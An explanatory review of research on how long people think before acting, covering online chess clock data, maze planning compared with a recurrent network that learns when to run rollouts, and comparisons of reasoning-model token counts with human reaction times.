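Experimenters who move a marker or set a deadline can tell what caused a pause, but their participants usually earn a few dollars for a task they have never seen. Chess players often have years of practice, and they want to win. They also play against a clock, so time spent on one move leaves less for the rest of the game. Because computer programs now play far better than any human, researchers can use them to estimate how much a player stood to gain from thinking longer about a position.

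Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games on Lichess, a website that records the players' clocks after every move. The games date from 2019 and cover the site's 11 standard time settings, which range from 60 seconds per player for the whole game to 30 minutes per player plus 20 seconds after every move. A player whose clock reaches zero loses. The researchers left out the start of each game, where players often follow openings they know by heart, and measured reaction time as the time each move used on the player's clock.

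### What a deeper search is worth

To measure the value of computation, Russek and colleagues needed to know which move a player would make with hardly any thought and which move was best. They estimated both with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. At a search depth of 1, Stockfish scores the board right after each possible move. At a depth of 15, it also works through replies and counter-replies, and it plays above grandmaster level. The benefit of computation is

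benefit = U(best move at depth 15) − U(best move at depth 1)

where U is the depth-15 estimate of the player's chance of winning after a move, leaving the clocks aside.

*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a position that players reached more than 12,000 times. At depth 1, the best move seems to be bringing the bishop from c8 to f5. At depth 15, the best move is bringing the queen from h3 to f5, with a benefit over the bishop move of about 15 percentage points in the chance of winning.

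In another common position, moving the queen from d8 to d5 is the best move at both depths, so the benefit is zero. It would still be zero if every other move lost the game, because a player who followed their first impression would already find the right move.

### Longer thinking where it pays

In all 11 settings, players took longer over moves with a higher benefit. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average reaction time rose by about 0.67 seconds in 60-second games and 6.7 seconds in 600-second games. These increases are large compared with the average time per move, which *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) reports as 1.6 seconds in one-minute Lichess games and 10.3 seconds in ten-minute games.

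Reaction times rise more slowly as the benefit grows. The square root of the benefit predicted reaction times better than the benefit itself. If times followed the square root exactly, half of the 6.7-second rise would come from the first 0.1 of benefit, because √0.1 is half of √0.4.

With 519 million moves, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more. Within a single player's game, the rank correlation between reaction time and benefit was only about 0.1 to 0.2, which means benefit accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation in the ranking of times. The correlation was low partly because the engine's estimate is only a rough guide to what a human could gain, but most of the variation in a player's times from move to move comes from other factors.

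The correlation was higher for players with higher Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. Russek and colleagues describe this difference as robust but modest. It might have arisen because Stockfish's initial evaluations resemble those of strong players, but it remained when they repeated the analysis with a program trained to imitate weaker players. That check changes the estimate of the move a player would make without thinking, but weak players may also gain less from thinking. If they can't find the idea that the engine finds at depth 15, they have little reason to look for it. The difference may therefore reflect what players can find as much as how well they ration their time.

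To avoid comparing thousands of different positions, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied the two described above in detail, so that players faced the same board in faster and slower games. With more time available, players spent much longer on the position with a benefit of 0.15 but only a little longer on the other. The extra time improved their moves only in the position with the 0.15 benefit, and the improvement levelled off after an initial rise. Weaker players added the most time there and improved the most, since stronger players already found good moves in the fastest games. So weaker players seem to use extra time where it helps, at least in this position. But the two positions may differ in many ways besides the benefit, and players choose how fast a game to play.

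### Deciding to think before knowing the answer

A player can't know the benefit of thinking before thinking, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which assumes the player has only a first impression of each move and some idea of how wrong it might be. They represented each move's true value as a bell curve centred on its depth-1 score, with a width equal to the difference between its depth-1 and depth-15 scores. The expected benefit is the average improvement across the possible outcomes of thinking.

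For two moves, the calculation is short. If one looks better by d, and the uncertainty about the difference has a standard deviation of s, then

expected benefit = s φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it to the left of a point. Suppose the moves look like 0.55 and 0.50 at first and turn out to be worth 0.65 and 0.40. Thinking doesn't change the choice, so the actual benefit is zero. But each first impression was off by 0.10, which makes s equal to √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14, and the expected benefit about 0.035. If the first impressions had been off by only 0.01 each, the expected benefit would be practically zero, and the player could safely move at once.

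Expected benefit predicted reaction times better than actual benefit did. It also predicted them in positions where the actual benefit was zero, as in the example. For those positions, Russek and colleagues estimate a slope of 42.5 seconds per unit, so an expected benefit of 0.035 would correspond to about 1.5 seconds more thinking. This is good evidence that players respond to the chance of being wrong, and not only to actual errors.

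The measure still assumes the player knows something they couldn't. Its uncertainty comes from the depth-15 search, so the imaginary player knows how far off each first impression is, though not in which direction. Russek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people could learn which features of a position make a first impression unreliable. The measure may also track how many captures and threats a position contains, since first impressions are most wrong in positions full of them. Players might slow down in those positions without estimating how much thinking would help.

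### The price of a second

A player who thinks for the right length of time also has to consider what the time is worth later. Russek and colleagues measured this from the results of the games. They grouped moves by the seconds left on the player's clock, T, and the engine's estimate of the player's chances, U, and counted how often the player went on to win. Calling that share V(T, U), the cost of spending t seconds is

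cost = V(T, U) − V(T − t, U)

They used only moves where the opponent had at least a minute left, or half a minute in the fastest games, because the two players' clocks tend to run down together.

The loss from using time grew faster than the time spent, and it was larger when the player had less time left. A simple formula with both properties is (t/T)², where t is the time spent and T is the time left. Under this formula, a player with 100 seconds left should spend at most 10 seconds to gain 0.01 in winning chances and at most 20 seconds to gain 0.04. With 50 seconds left, the limits are 5 and 10 seconds. The longest worthwhile time therefore rises with the square root of the benefit, which resembles the flattening in players' reaction times.

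Russek and colleagues got a similar pattern when they used the measured winning rates instead of a formula. To estimate how long it takes to find a better move, they multiplied Stockfish's search time by 20,000. That number sets the general level of the predicted times, so only the pattern of those times can count as evidence. The flattening could also come from Hick's law, in which reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options.

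Real players departed from the model in two ways. Under the model, players should move faster as the clock runs down, but real players were slowest partway through their time and faster at the start and end. They may have been fast at the start because they still had openings in mind. The model also implies that the setting shouldn't matter once the time left is known, but players with the same time left, the same chances and the same benefit still moved at different speeds in different settings. Russek and colleagues suggest that people may learn a typical pace for each setting and reuse it. Such a pace is similar to the waiting habits in reaching experiments, and it would make players seem to weigh what they lose by using time, even if they rarely do.

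### Why long thinks look bad

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied 80,359 moves by professionals who each had at least two hours for a game. For every extra minute a player spent on a move, the chance that it was the engine's best move was 2.3 percentage points lower. We might expect the opposite if players think longer where thinking helps.

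The professionals took longer when they had more time left, when the engine had to search more of the tree, and when the best two moves were close in value. They thought for about 35 seconds less when the best move was one pawn better than the next best. After Sunde and colleagues controlled for these factors, each extra minute of thinking was still associated with a 1.6-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move.

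Howard found that extra thinking time improves chess moves, even though the moves people spend longer on tend to be worse. On Lichess, each extra second spent on a move was associated with a result 0.04 pawns worse in three-minute games and 0.02 pawns worse in five-minute games. But at the same turn, the same player takes about 1.7 seconds longer in a five-minute game than in a three-minute one, simply because there is more time. Those slower moves are about 0.05 pawns better, or 0.03 pawns per extra second.

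Suppose a player loses 0.2 pawns on an easy move and 0.8 on a hard one when they move instantly, and each second of thought saves 0.03. They spend 2 seconds on the easy move and 12 on the hard one:

| Move | Loss if played instantly | Seconds spent | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 12 | 0.44 |

The extra time spent on the hard move saved the player 0.30 pawns, because they would have lost 0.74 pawns if they had spent only 2 seconds on it. But the hard move took 10 seconds longer than the easy one and still lost 0.30 pawns more, so comparing the two makes time seem to worsen moves by 0.03 pawns a second.

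Better measures of difficulty would not completely remove the link between slow moves and worse moves. Sunde and colleagues point out that optimal stopping predicts this link even among equally hard positions, because players who see the answer early also stop early.

### Whether players stop at the right moment

Players can think longer when it helps and still not spend the right amount of time. Howard tested whether the last second a player spends on a move raises their chance of winning as much as having one second less on the clock lowers it. Howard estimated the loss from how winning rates change with the time left on the clock, and the gain by matching moves by the same player, at the same turn and with a similar evaluation, in games with different time limits.

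Comparing a move with a matched move from the next shorter type of game overstates the value of the last second spent on it, because early seconds of thought improve a move more than later ones. If even this overestimate is smaller than the loss from having one second less for later moves, players are thinking for too long.

| Time for the game | Gain from one more second (upper estimate, percentage points) | Loss from one second less on the clock |
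|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.78 | 4.27 |
| 1 minute | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| 3 minutes | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 5 minutes | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10 minutes | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 15 minutes | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Players clearly spent too long in the two fastest kinds of game. The five-minute result is weaker because it is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the ten-minute and fifteen-minute games, the upper estimate is above the loss, as it would be if players chose well. Howard roughly calculates that players thought about 40% too long in the 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games.

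The mistakes came mostly from weaker players and from moves made with little time left. In the fastest games, the least skilled fifth of players gave up three to six times as much as they gained with their last second. For the most skilled fifth, Howard couldn't detect any difference between gain and loss. This measure of the gain leaves out any benefit that thinking now has for later moves, but strong players probably prepare for later moves more, and they are the ones who showed no detectable difference.

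In one-minute games, Lichess also warns players when they have 10 seconds left, by playing a beep and turning the clock red. After the beep, players moved faster and made larger mistakes, and weaker players reacted more strongly. Howard argues that speeding up helped them, since they had been spending too long, but can't rule out that they sped up too much. The clock had been on the screen all along, so if players had been considering how much each second mattered, a beep should have made little difference.

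Howard's results fit those of Russek and colleagues if players adjust their thinking in the right direction but not by the right amount.

### What chess leaves out of the clock

Chess players can also think during their opponent's turn. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses this mathematically, with both players able to prepare while only the player to move loses time. A short reaction time may therefore follow a minute of thought that the player's own clock did not record. In the professional games, players replied about 15 seconds faster when the opponent had just made the engine's best move. They may have expected the move and prepared a reply, but bad moves may also take longer to punish.

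Engines also evaluate positions differently from people. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines positions that engines rate as equal but where one side does worse in practice. The player on that side thought 67% longer. A measure of benefit based on engine ratings can leave out what makes such positions hard for people.

Lichess exports clock times to the nearest second, as *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) notes, so researchers can see a 0.67-second effect in the average of millions of moves but not in a handful. The clocks are too coarse for studying the pauses of 50 or 100 milliseconds that researchers measure in maze and reaching experiments.

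In a maze experiment, the experimenter chooses the layout, and nobody can prepare before it appears. Ho and colleagues could move a marker at random, while chess players help to create the positions they have to think about. A strong player may steer towards complicated positions, and a player short of time may avoid them. Mazes are also small enough that researchers can calculate how much planning each square requires.

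Results from millions of chess positions don't depend on a few odd layouts, as results from 50 mazes might. Researchers can also compare beginners with masters, and measure how much using a second of thinking time hurts a player. In the maze experiments, thinking for longer took only a little of the participants' own time, and nobody knows how much they minded.

The professional games also provide evidence on whether players reuse plans from one move to the next. After controlling for the opponent's thinking time, Sunde and colleagues found that for each extra minute players spent on one move, they spent only 0.5 to 0.75 seconds less on their next. Players who reused much of a plan should have saved more time than that. But a hard position usually stays hard for several moves, which would hide some of the saving, and the opponent's reply can make a plan useless.

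### Value of computation and planning cost

Russek and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both present their results as support for the idea that people ration their thinking, but they relate thinking time to different things. If people are sensitive to the value of computation, they think longer when they have more to gain from thinking. If they are sensitive to planning cost, they think longer when the right amount of planning is larger, and that amount may be large even when their first impression is already correct.

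When an opponent takes a queen and the player can take one back, the right move is usually obvious, so the value of computation is close to zero. But choosing that move still takes information. Positions in professional games have about 30 legal moves on average, so committing to one move instead of picking at random from all of them takes ln 30, or 3.40 nats. If two moves are equally good, choosing between them at random takes only ln 15, or 2.71 nats.

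Suppose the player's first impression of each move could be off by 0.10:

| First impression of the best two moves | Expected benefit of thinking | Information needed for this move (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.0001 | 3.40 |
| 0.50 and 0.50, and they really are equal | 0.056 | 2.71 |

If the later moves need equal planning, the planning cost predicts a longer pause for the obvious move, while the expected benefit predicts a longer pause for the tie. The evidence from chess favours the expected benefit, because professionals took longer when the best two moves were close in value. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports the same for strong players in fast games on Lichess, although they thought longest when the gap in value was about a tenth of a pawn, not zero. Positions with no gap may include many where any sensible move will do, so players have less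 reason to compare moves.

The planning-cost theory would account better for the recapture if its default were the player's habits. If habit gives the obvious move a probability of 0.9, choosing it takes only 0.11 nats. But if habit gives each of two equally good moves a probability of 0.45, choosing between them at random also takes 0.11 nats. The theory would then predict equal pauses and still not explain why players take longer to choose between moves of similar value.

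As in the comparison with Woodford's model, the two measures disagree because planning cost doesn't include the effort of finding out which option is better. The actual benefit in Russek and colleagues' first analysis doesn't include that effort either, so the benefit is zero when the options are tied. Their players' times followed the expected benefit more closely, which suggests that people spend time finding out whether a choice matters.

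The chess results don't refute the idea of partial plans, because none of the studies measures whether players leave later moves vague. The benefit of computation also treats thinking as a single step that either happens or doesn't, whereas Russek and colleagues say that real planning is probably incremental, with players deciding as they go whether to continue. Calculating a planning cost for chess isn't practical, since the calculation was already long for a small maze and chess has more than 5 × 10⁴² possible positions. A direct comparison would need a game small enough to solve completely, with a clock and a penalty for each second.

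## Human thinking time compared with artificial agents

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave people and an artificial agent a maze of 16 squares with a 20-second time limit. The agent could use its time either to move or to imagine a route. They rewarded it for reaching the goal but never told it when imagining a route was worthwhile. If the agent learns to pause in the same places as people, then people's pauses probably also fall where thinking helps. The argument is indirect, because a person and a network may pause on the same square for different reasons.

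### Separating thinking from seeing and moving

Jensen and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed 94 of them, leaving out six who were slow even when they had nothing to work out. Each 20-second round had new walls on a four-by-four grid and a hidden goal, and anyone who left the grid on one side reappeared on the other. After a person found the goal, the program moved them to a random square, and they had to get back to the goal as many times as they could before the round ended. They earned a fifth of a cent per arrival, so, unlike in Ho and colleagues' mazes, each second of thinking left less time to earn.

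In some extra rounds, the screen showed the best path, so people only had to follow it. Jensen and colleagues used each person's reaction times in these guided rounds to estimate the delay due to perceiving the maze and pressing a key. In the ordinary rounds, they then estimated

thinking time = reaction time − average of the delays shorter than that reaction time

Suppose a person's delay in the guided rounds is 250 milliseconds half the time and 350 the other half. If they press a key after 600 milliseconds in an ordinary round, the average delay is 300, which leaves 300 for thinking. If they press after 300 milliseconds, the delay must have been 250, which leaves 50.

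Like Donders's subtraction, this assumes that the other steps take equally long with and without the thinking. That may not hold here, because someone following a marked path can prepare the next few key presses. Their delays may therefore be shorter than in an ordinary round, which would make the estimated thinking times too long. Jensen and colleagues estimated a separate delay for the first move after each jump, which removes some of the time people need to find their new position. People in Ho and colleagues' jump experiment may also have needed time to find the marker. Several other ways of estimating the delay gave Jensen and colleagues similar results. They use "thinking" for any internal computation that guides a choice, whether or not the person is aware of it.

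### A network that can pause

The agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state over from one step to the next. At each step it could move one square, which took 400 milliseconds of the round, or run a rollout, which took 120. In a rollout, the network simulated up to eight moves that it was currently inclined to make, stopping early if the simulated route reached the goal. The simulated moves and whether they reached the goal then became an extra input to the network. A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first simulated move, and one that failed made it less likely.

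A rollout therefore takes as much time as 0.3 moves. If a wrong turn would add two moves, or 800 milliseconds, a rollout saves time on average when it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 15 percentage points. The network learned when to run rollouts without this formula, through eight million practice rounds in mazes drawn from about 270 million possible ones. The researchers then froze its connections.

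After training, rollouts made up about 30% of the network's steps. When Jensen and colleagues blocked the rollouts, the network reached the goal less often. It also did worse when they kept the number of rollouts the same but randomized their timing, so the network had learned when a rollout would help as well as how to use one.

This suggests an answer to the regress objection, since the network doesn't have to solve the maze to find out whether thinking is worthwhile. The effort of learning when to think was spread over millions of earlier rounds. But the people in the experiment did well right after reading the instructions, so they must have brought any such skill from other tasks.

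The network also runs rollouts one at a time, without a number fixed in advance, and is less likely to run another after a successful rollout than after a failed one. In this respect it is closer to optimal stopping than to Ho and colleagues' theory.

### How closely the pauses matched

Jensen and colleagues compared the network with people by making it follow each participant's path. On every new square, they recorded the probability that the network would run a rollout and correlated it with the person's thinking time on that square.

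| Predictor of human thinking time | Average correlation | Approximate share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 | 7.4% |
| Network's probability of a rollout | 0.186 | 3.5% |
| Network's probability of a rollout, with distance removed | 0.070 | 0.5% |

People and the network both thought longer when they were further from the goal, but the number of squares to the goal predicted people's thinking times better than the network did. Single reaction times are noisy, so we should expect low correlations, as in online chess. Noise can't explain why the network did worse than distance, though, because both were predicting the same times.

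To control for distance from the goal, the researchers subtracted the average thinking time and average rollout probability at each distance from the individual values. The remaining correlation was 0.070 with a standard error of 0.006, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. Among squares equally far from the goal, people tended to pause slightly longer on those where a network trained to use its time well was also more likely to pause.

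Part of this remainder probably comes from the first move after a jump, where both people and the network thought longer, as any account in which people plan a route on arrival predicts. The rest could come from people pausing where thinking helps most, but it could also come from pauses at squares where no direction stands out, which evidence accumulation predicts too. Jensen and colleagues removed only the effect of distance. They didn't test whether the correlation remains after removing the effect of the difference in value between the best two moves, or of the number of squares A* examines. The remainder is therefore a small piece of evidence that people adapt their thinking to more than distance, and it doesn't favour meta-planning over the rival accounts.

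The network is also only one possible standard. Its pauses were about 50 milliseconds shorter than people's on average, which could partly be because the researchers counted each rollout as 120 milliseconds. Smaller networks often ran more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size ran fewer with practice. The right amount of thinking therefore depends on who is doing it, so a person with little practice may be right to pause where a well-trained network would move at once.

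Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from three rats that ran through a similar maze. How long the rats stayed at one reward before setting off for the next was unrelated to how far away the next one was. They had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, so they could think without losing time, and they may have used the wait to plan. While a rat stands still, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, sometimes fire in the order they would if the rat were running along a path. When such a sequence led to the goal, the rat's next move matched the sequence's first step 62% of the time, compared with 40% for sequences that led elsewhere. The recordings can't establish that the sequences caused the choices, but they suggest that an animal can plan during a pause even when the length of the pause doesn't reflect the planning. Pause length is a better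 measure of planning when time is scarce.

### Written reasoning in place of seconds

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with large reasoning models, which were not designed as models of human planning. These are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers train them by rewarding correct answers, with no target for how long the steps should be. Their paper, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compares the length of the models' written reasoning with people's reaction times on the same problems.

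The researchers measured the length of the models' reasoning in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that the time a computer takes depends more on the hardware than on the problem. The study covered seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, were the most demanding for both.

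*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, the correlation between token counts and human times averaged 0.57 within a single kind of problem, so token counts explained about a third of the variation. Across the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it compares only seven averages, and almost any measure of difficulty would rank simple sums below grid puzzles. The 0.57 is more interesting because it means the model's reasoning tended to be longer on the same sums or syllogisms that took people longer.

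### The dispute over token counts

The journal that published the study printed three critical letters in 2026. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour in two systems doesn't mean they work in the same way. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical fact that needs an explanation, whatever the mechanism is.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the written reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as double-digit ones, whereas people take longer to add double-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that models simply reproduce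 this pattern.

If a model can answer equally well without the written steps, their length can't measure how much computation the answer required. That weakens the description of token counts as a "cost of thinking", but the correlation would remain, because length could still increase with difficulty for another reason. De Varda and colleagues replied that written reasoning is linked to accuracy, and that token counts rise with the features that make arithmetic hard for people, such as carrying a digit or adding a third number.

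In a letter, Yueqing Hu suggested that a model's written reasoning may be scaffolding that shapes the next words without recording the computation behind them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a related finding that removing half of a model's written reasoning barely harms its performance. De Varda and colleagues answered that the text need not be a transparent record, just as people's spoken accounts of their thinking are not. They claim only that people and models devote more effort to the same problems, and leave open whether the two take the same steps.

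Hu then ran a further test with Tianhong Wang, using two of OpenAI's open models at three settings of reasoning effort. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder arithmetic problems, the models used more tokens on the harder ones. This contradicts Vankov and colleagues' result for single- and double-digit sums, which came from 12 problems. The correlation with human times stayed the same at all three settings, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the settings barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic.

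Earlier work by Hu and others addresses the training-data explanation more directly. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one, the smaller models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If models matched people only because they copied long solutions to hard problems, imitation should have preserved the match.

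Even so, a system can write more on harder problems without controlling how much it thinks. Zhimin Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked models to find which two of several variables determined an outcome. There are 3 possible pairs with 3 variables and 120 with 16. The models' reasoning grew longer with more variables, but it would also do so under a fixed procedure that checks every pair. Their choice of method is better evidence of adaptation. They mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but more often used each observation to rule out several pairs at once when there were many. They learned this without any explicit reward for saving computation. The experiment did not include human times for comparison.

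### Registering difficulty and allocating thought

Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, distinguishes two things that a correlation across problems mixes together. Difficulty registration means taking longer over harder problems. Deliberation allocation is how a person or model distributes further work after encountering the difficulty, including when to continue or give up.

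An invented example makes the difference clear. Suppose people and a model each solve 80% of their attempts at an easy puzzle and 40% of their attempts at a hard one:

| | Easy puzzle, solved | Easy puzzle, failed | Average | Hard puzzle, solved | Hard puzzle, failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (seconds) | 20 | 15 | 19 | 60 | 45 | 51 |
| Model (tokens) | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 3,900 |

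On average, people and the model both take longer on the harder puzzle. But people's failed attempts are short, perhaps because they gave up, whereas the model's are long.

Wang found this pattern in the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. The main test used 400 ARC-style puzzles with 4,091 human attempts. For five reasoning models, token counts correlated with human times across puzzles at between 0.16 and 0.30. For DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, the correlation was −0.05. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failures, while the models' failures were about 26% longer than their successes. In a joint analysis, the ratio of successful to failed durations was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 on a logarithmic scale, 95% confidence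 interval −0.81 to −0.50).

In the pooled human data, successful and failed attempts took almost the same time because two patterns nearly cancelled out. People solved easy puzzles quickly and often, which made successes look fast, but on any one puzzle, successful attempts were slower than failed ones. Difficulty similarly hid the benefit of slower moves in Howard's chess data.

The human result may reflect decisions about thinking less than it appears to. People had to draw their answers on a grid, and a complete answer takes more clicks than an abandoned one. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the extra time on successful attempts fell from 27% to about 13%. The released data also don't identify the participants, so some of the remaining gap could come from differences between people. If some work carefully and others click through for the payment, successes will be slower than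 failures even if nobody adjusts their effort to the puzzle.

The comparison among models has a different weakness. Each model tried each puzzle once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle, adjusting for how much each model generally writes. A long failure may therefore mean that the puzzle was especially hard for that model. The four models with enough data solved only 5% to 20% of the puzzles they attempted, and all six models in the study were open, so stronger models may behave differently.

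Two other tasks gave mixed support. On questions about everyday physical and social situations, the models' failures were again longer than their successes. People's successes were slightly longer than their failures, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On problems about relations between objects, the models' successes were longer than their failures when Wang analysed the models alone, but shorter in the joint analysis with people. Neither result is reliable, because each model made only five to eight errors on these problems.

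In some other settings, failures do take longer than successes. *How AI agents search* reports that agents looking up answers usually left shorter records when they were right, but the difference was small and didn't appear in every agent. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on surgery exam questions it got right and 2.5 on those it got wrong. That comparison doesn't control for question difficulty, so the missed questions may just have been harder.

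Wang explains the difference through the value of computation. A person stops when more thinking seems unlikely to help, or when they would rather do something else. A model's training may favour longer text even if the extra text doesn't improve the answer. Failed attempts at the grid puzzles contained more phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of similar length, and failed attempts at the relational problems contained more repetition. Both findings fit the idea that the models continued without making progress, but neither shows that stopping earlier would have been better.

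### What agreement across problems can support

Artificial agents and people can take longer on the same problems without allocating their thinking in the same way. The match between token counts and human times is evidence only that the same problems take long. The same is true of most of the match between Jensen and colleagues' network and people, because distance to the goal accounts for much of it. The link between planning cost and pauses in Ho and colleagues' first maze experiment has the same limit.

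Evidence about how thinking time is allocated has to come from changing that time, as Jensen and colleagues did when they moved their network's rollouts to random moments. Wang proposes a similar test for language models. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times, limit its reasoning to a randomly chosen number of tokens each time, and measure how often it succeeds at each limit. If the success rate levels off at a limit well below the length of unlimited attempts, the extra reasoning adds little.

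Researchers could do the same with people by randomly assigning time limits for each puzzle or maze and measuring how much each extra second improves the result. A second group would then solve the same problems without a limit. If people allocate their thinking time well, the second group should spend longest on the problems where extra time helped the first group most, even when other problems are just as hard.
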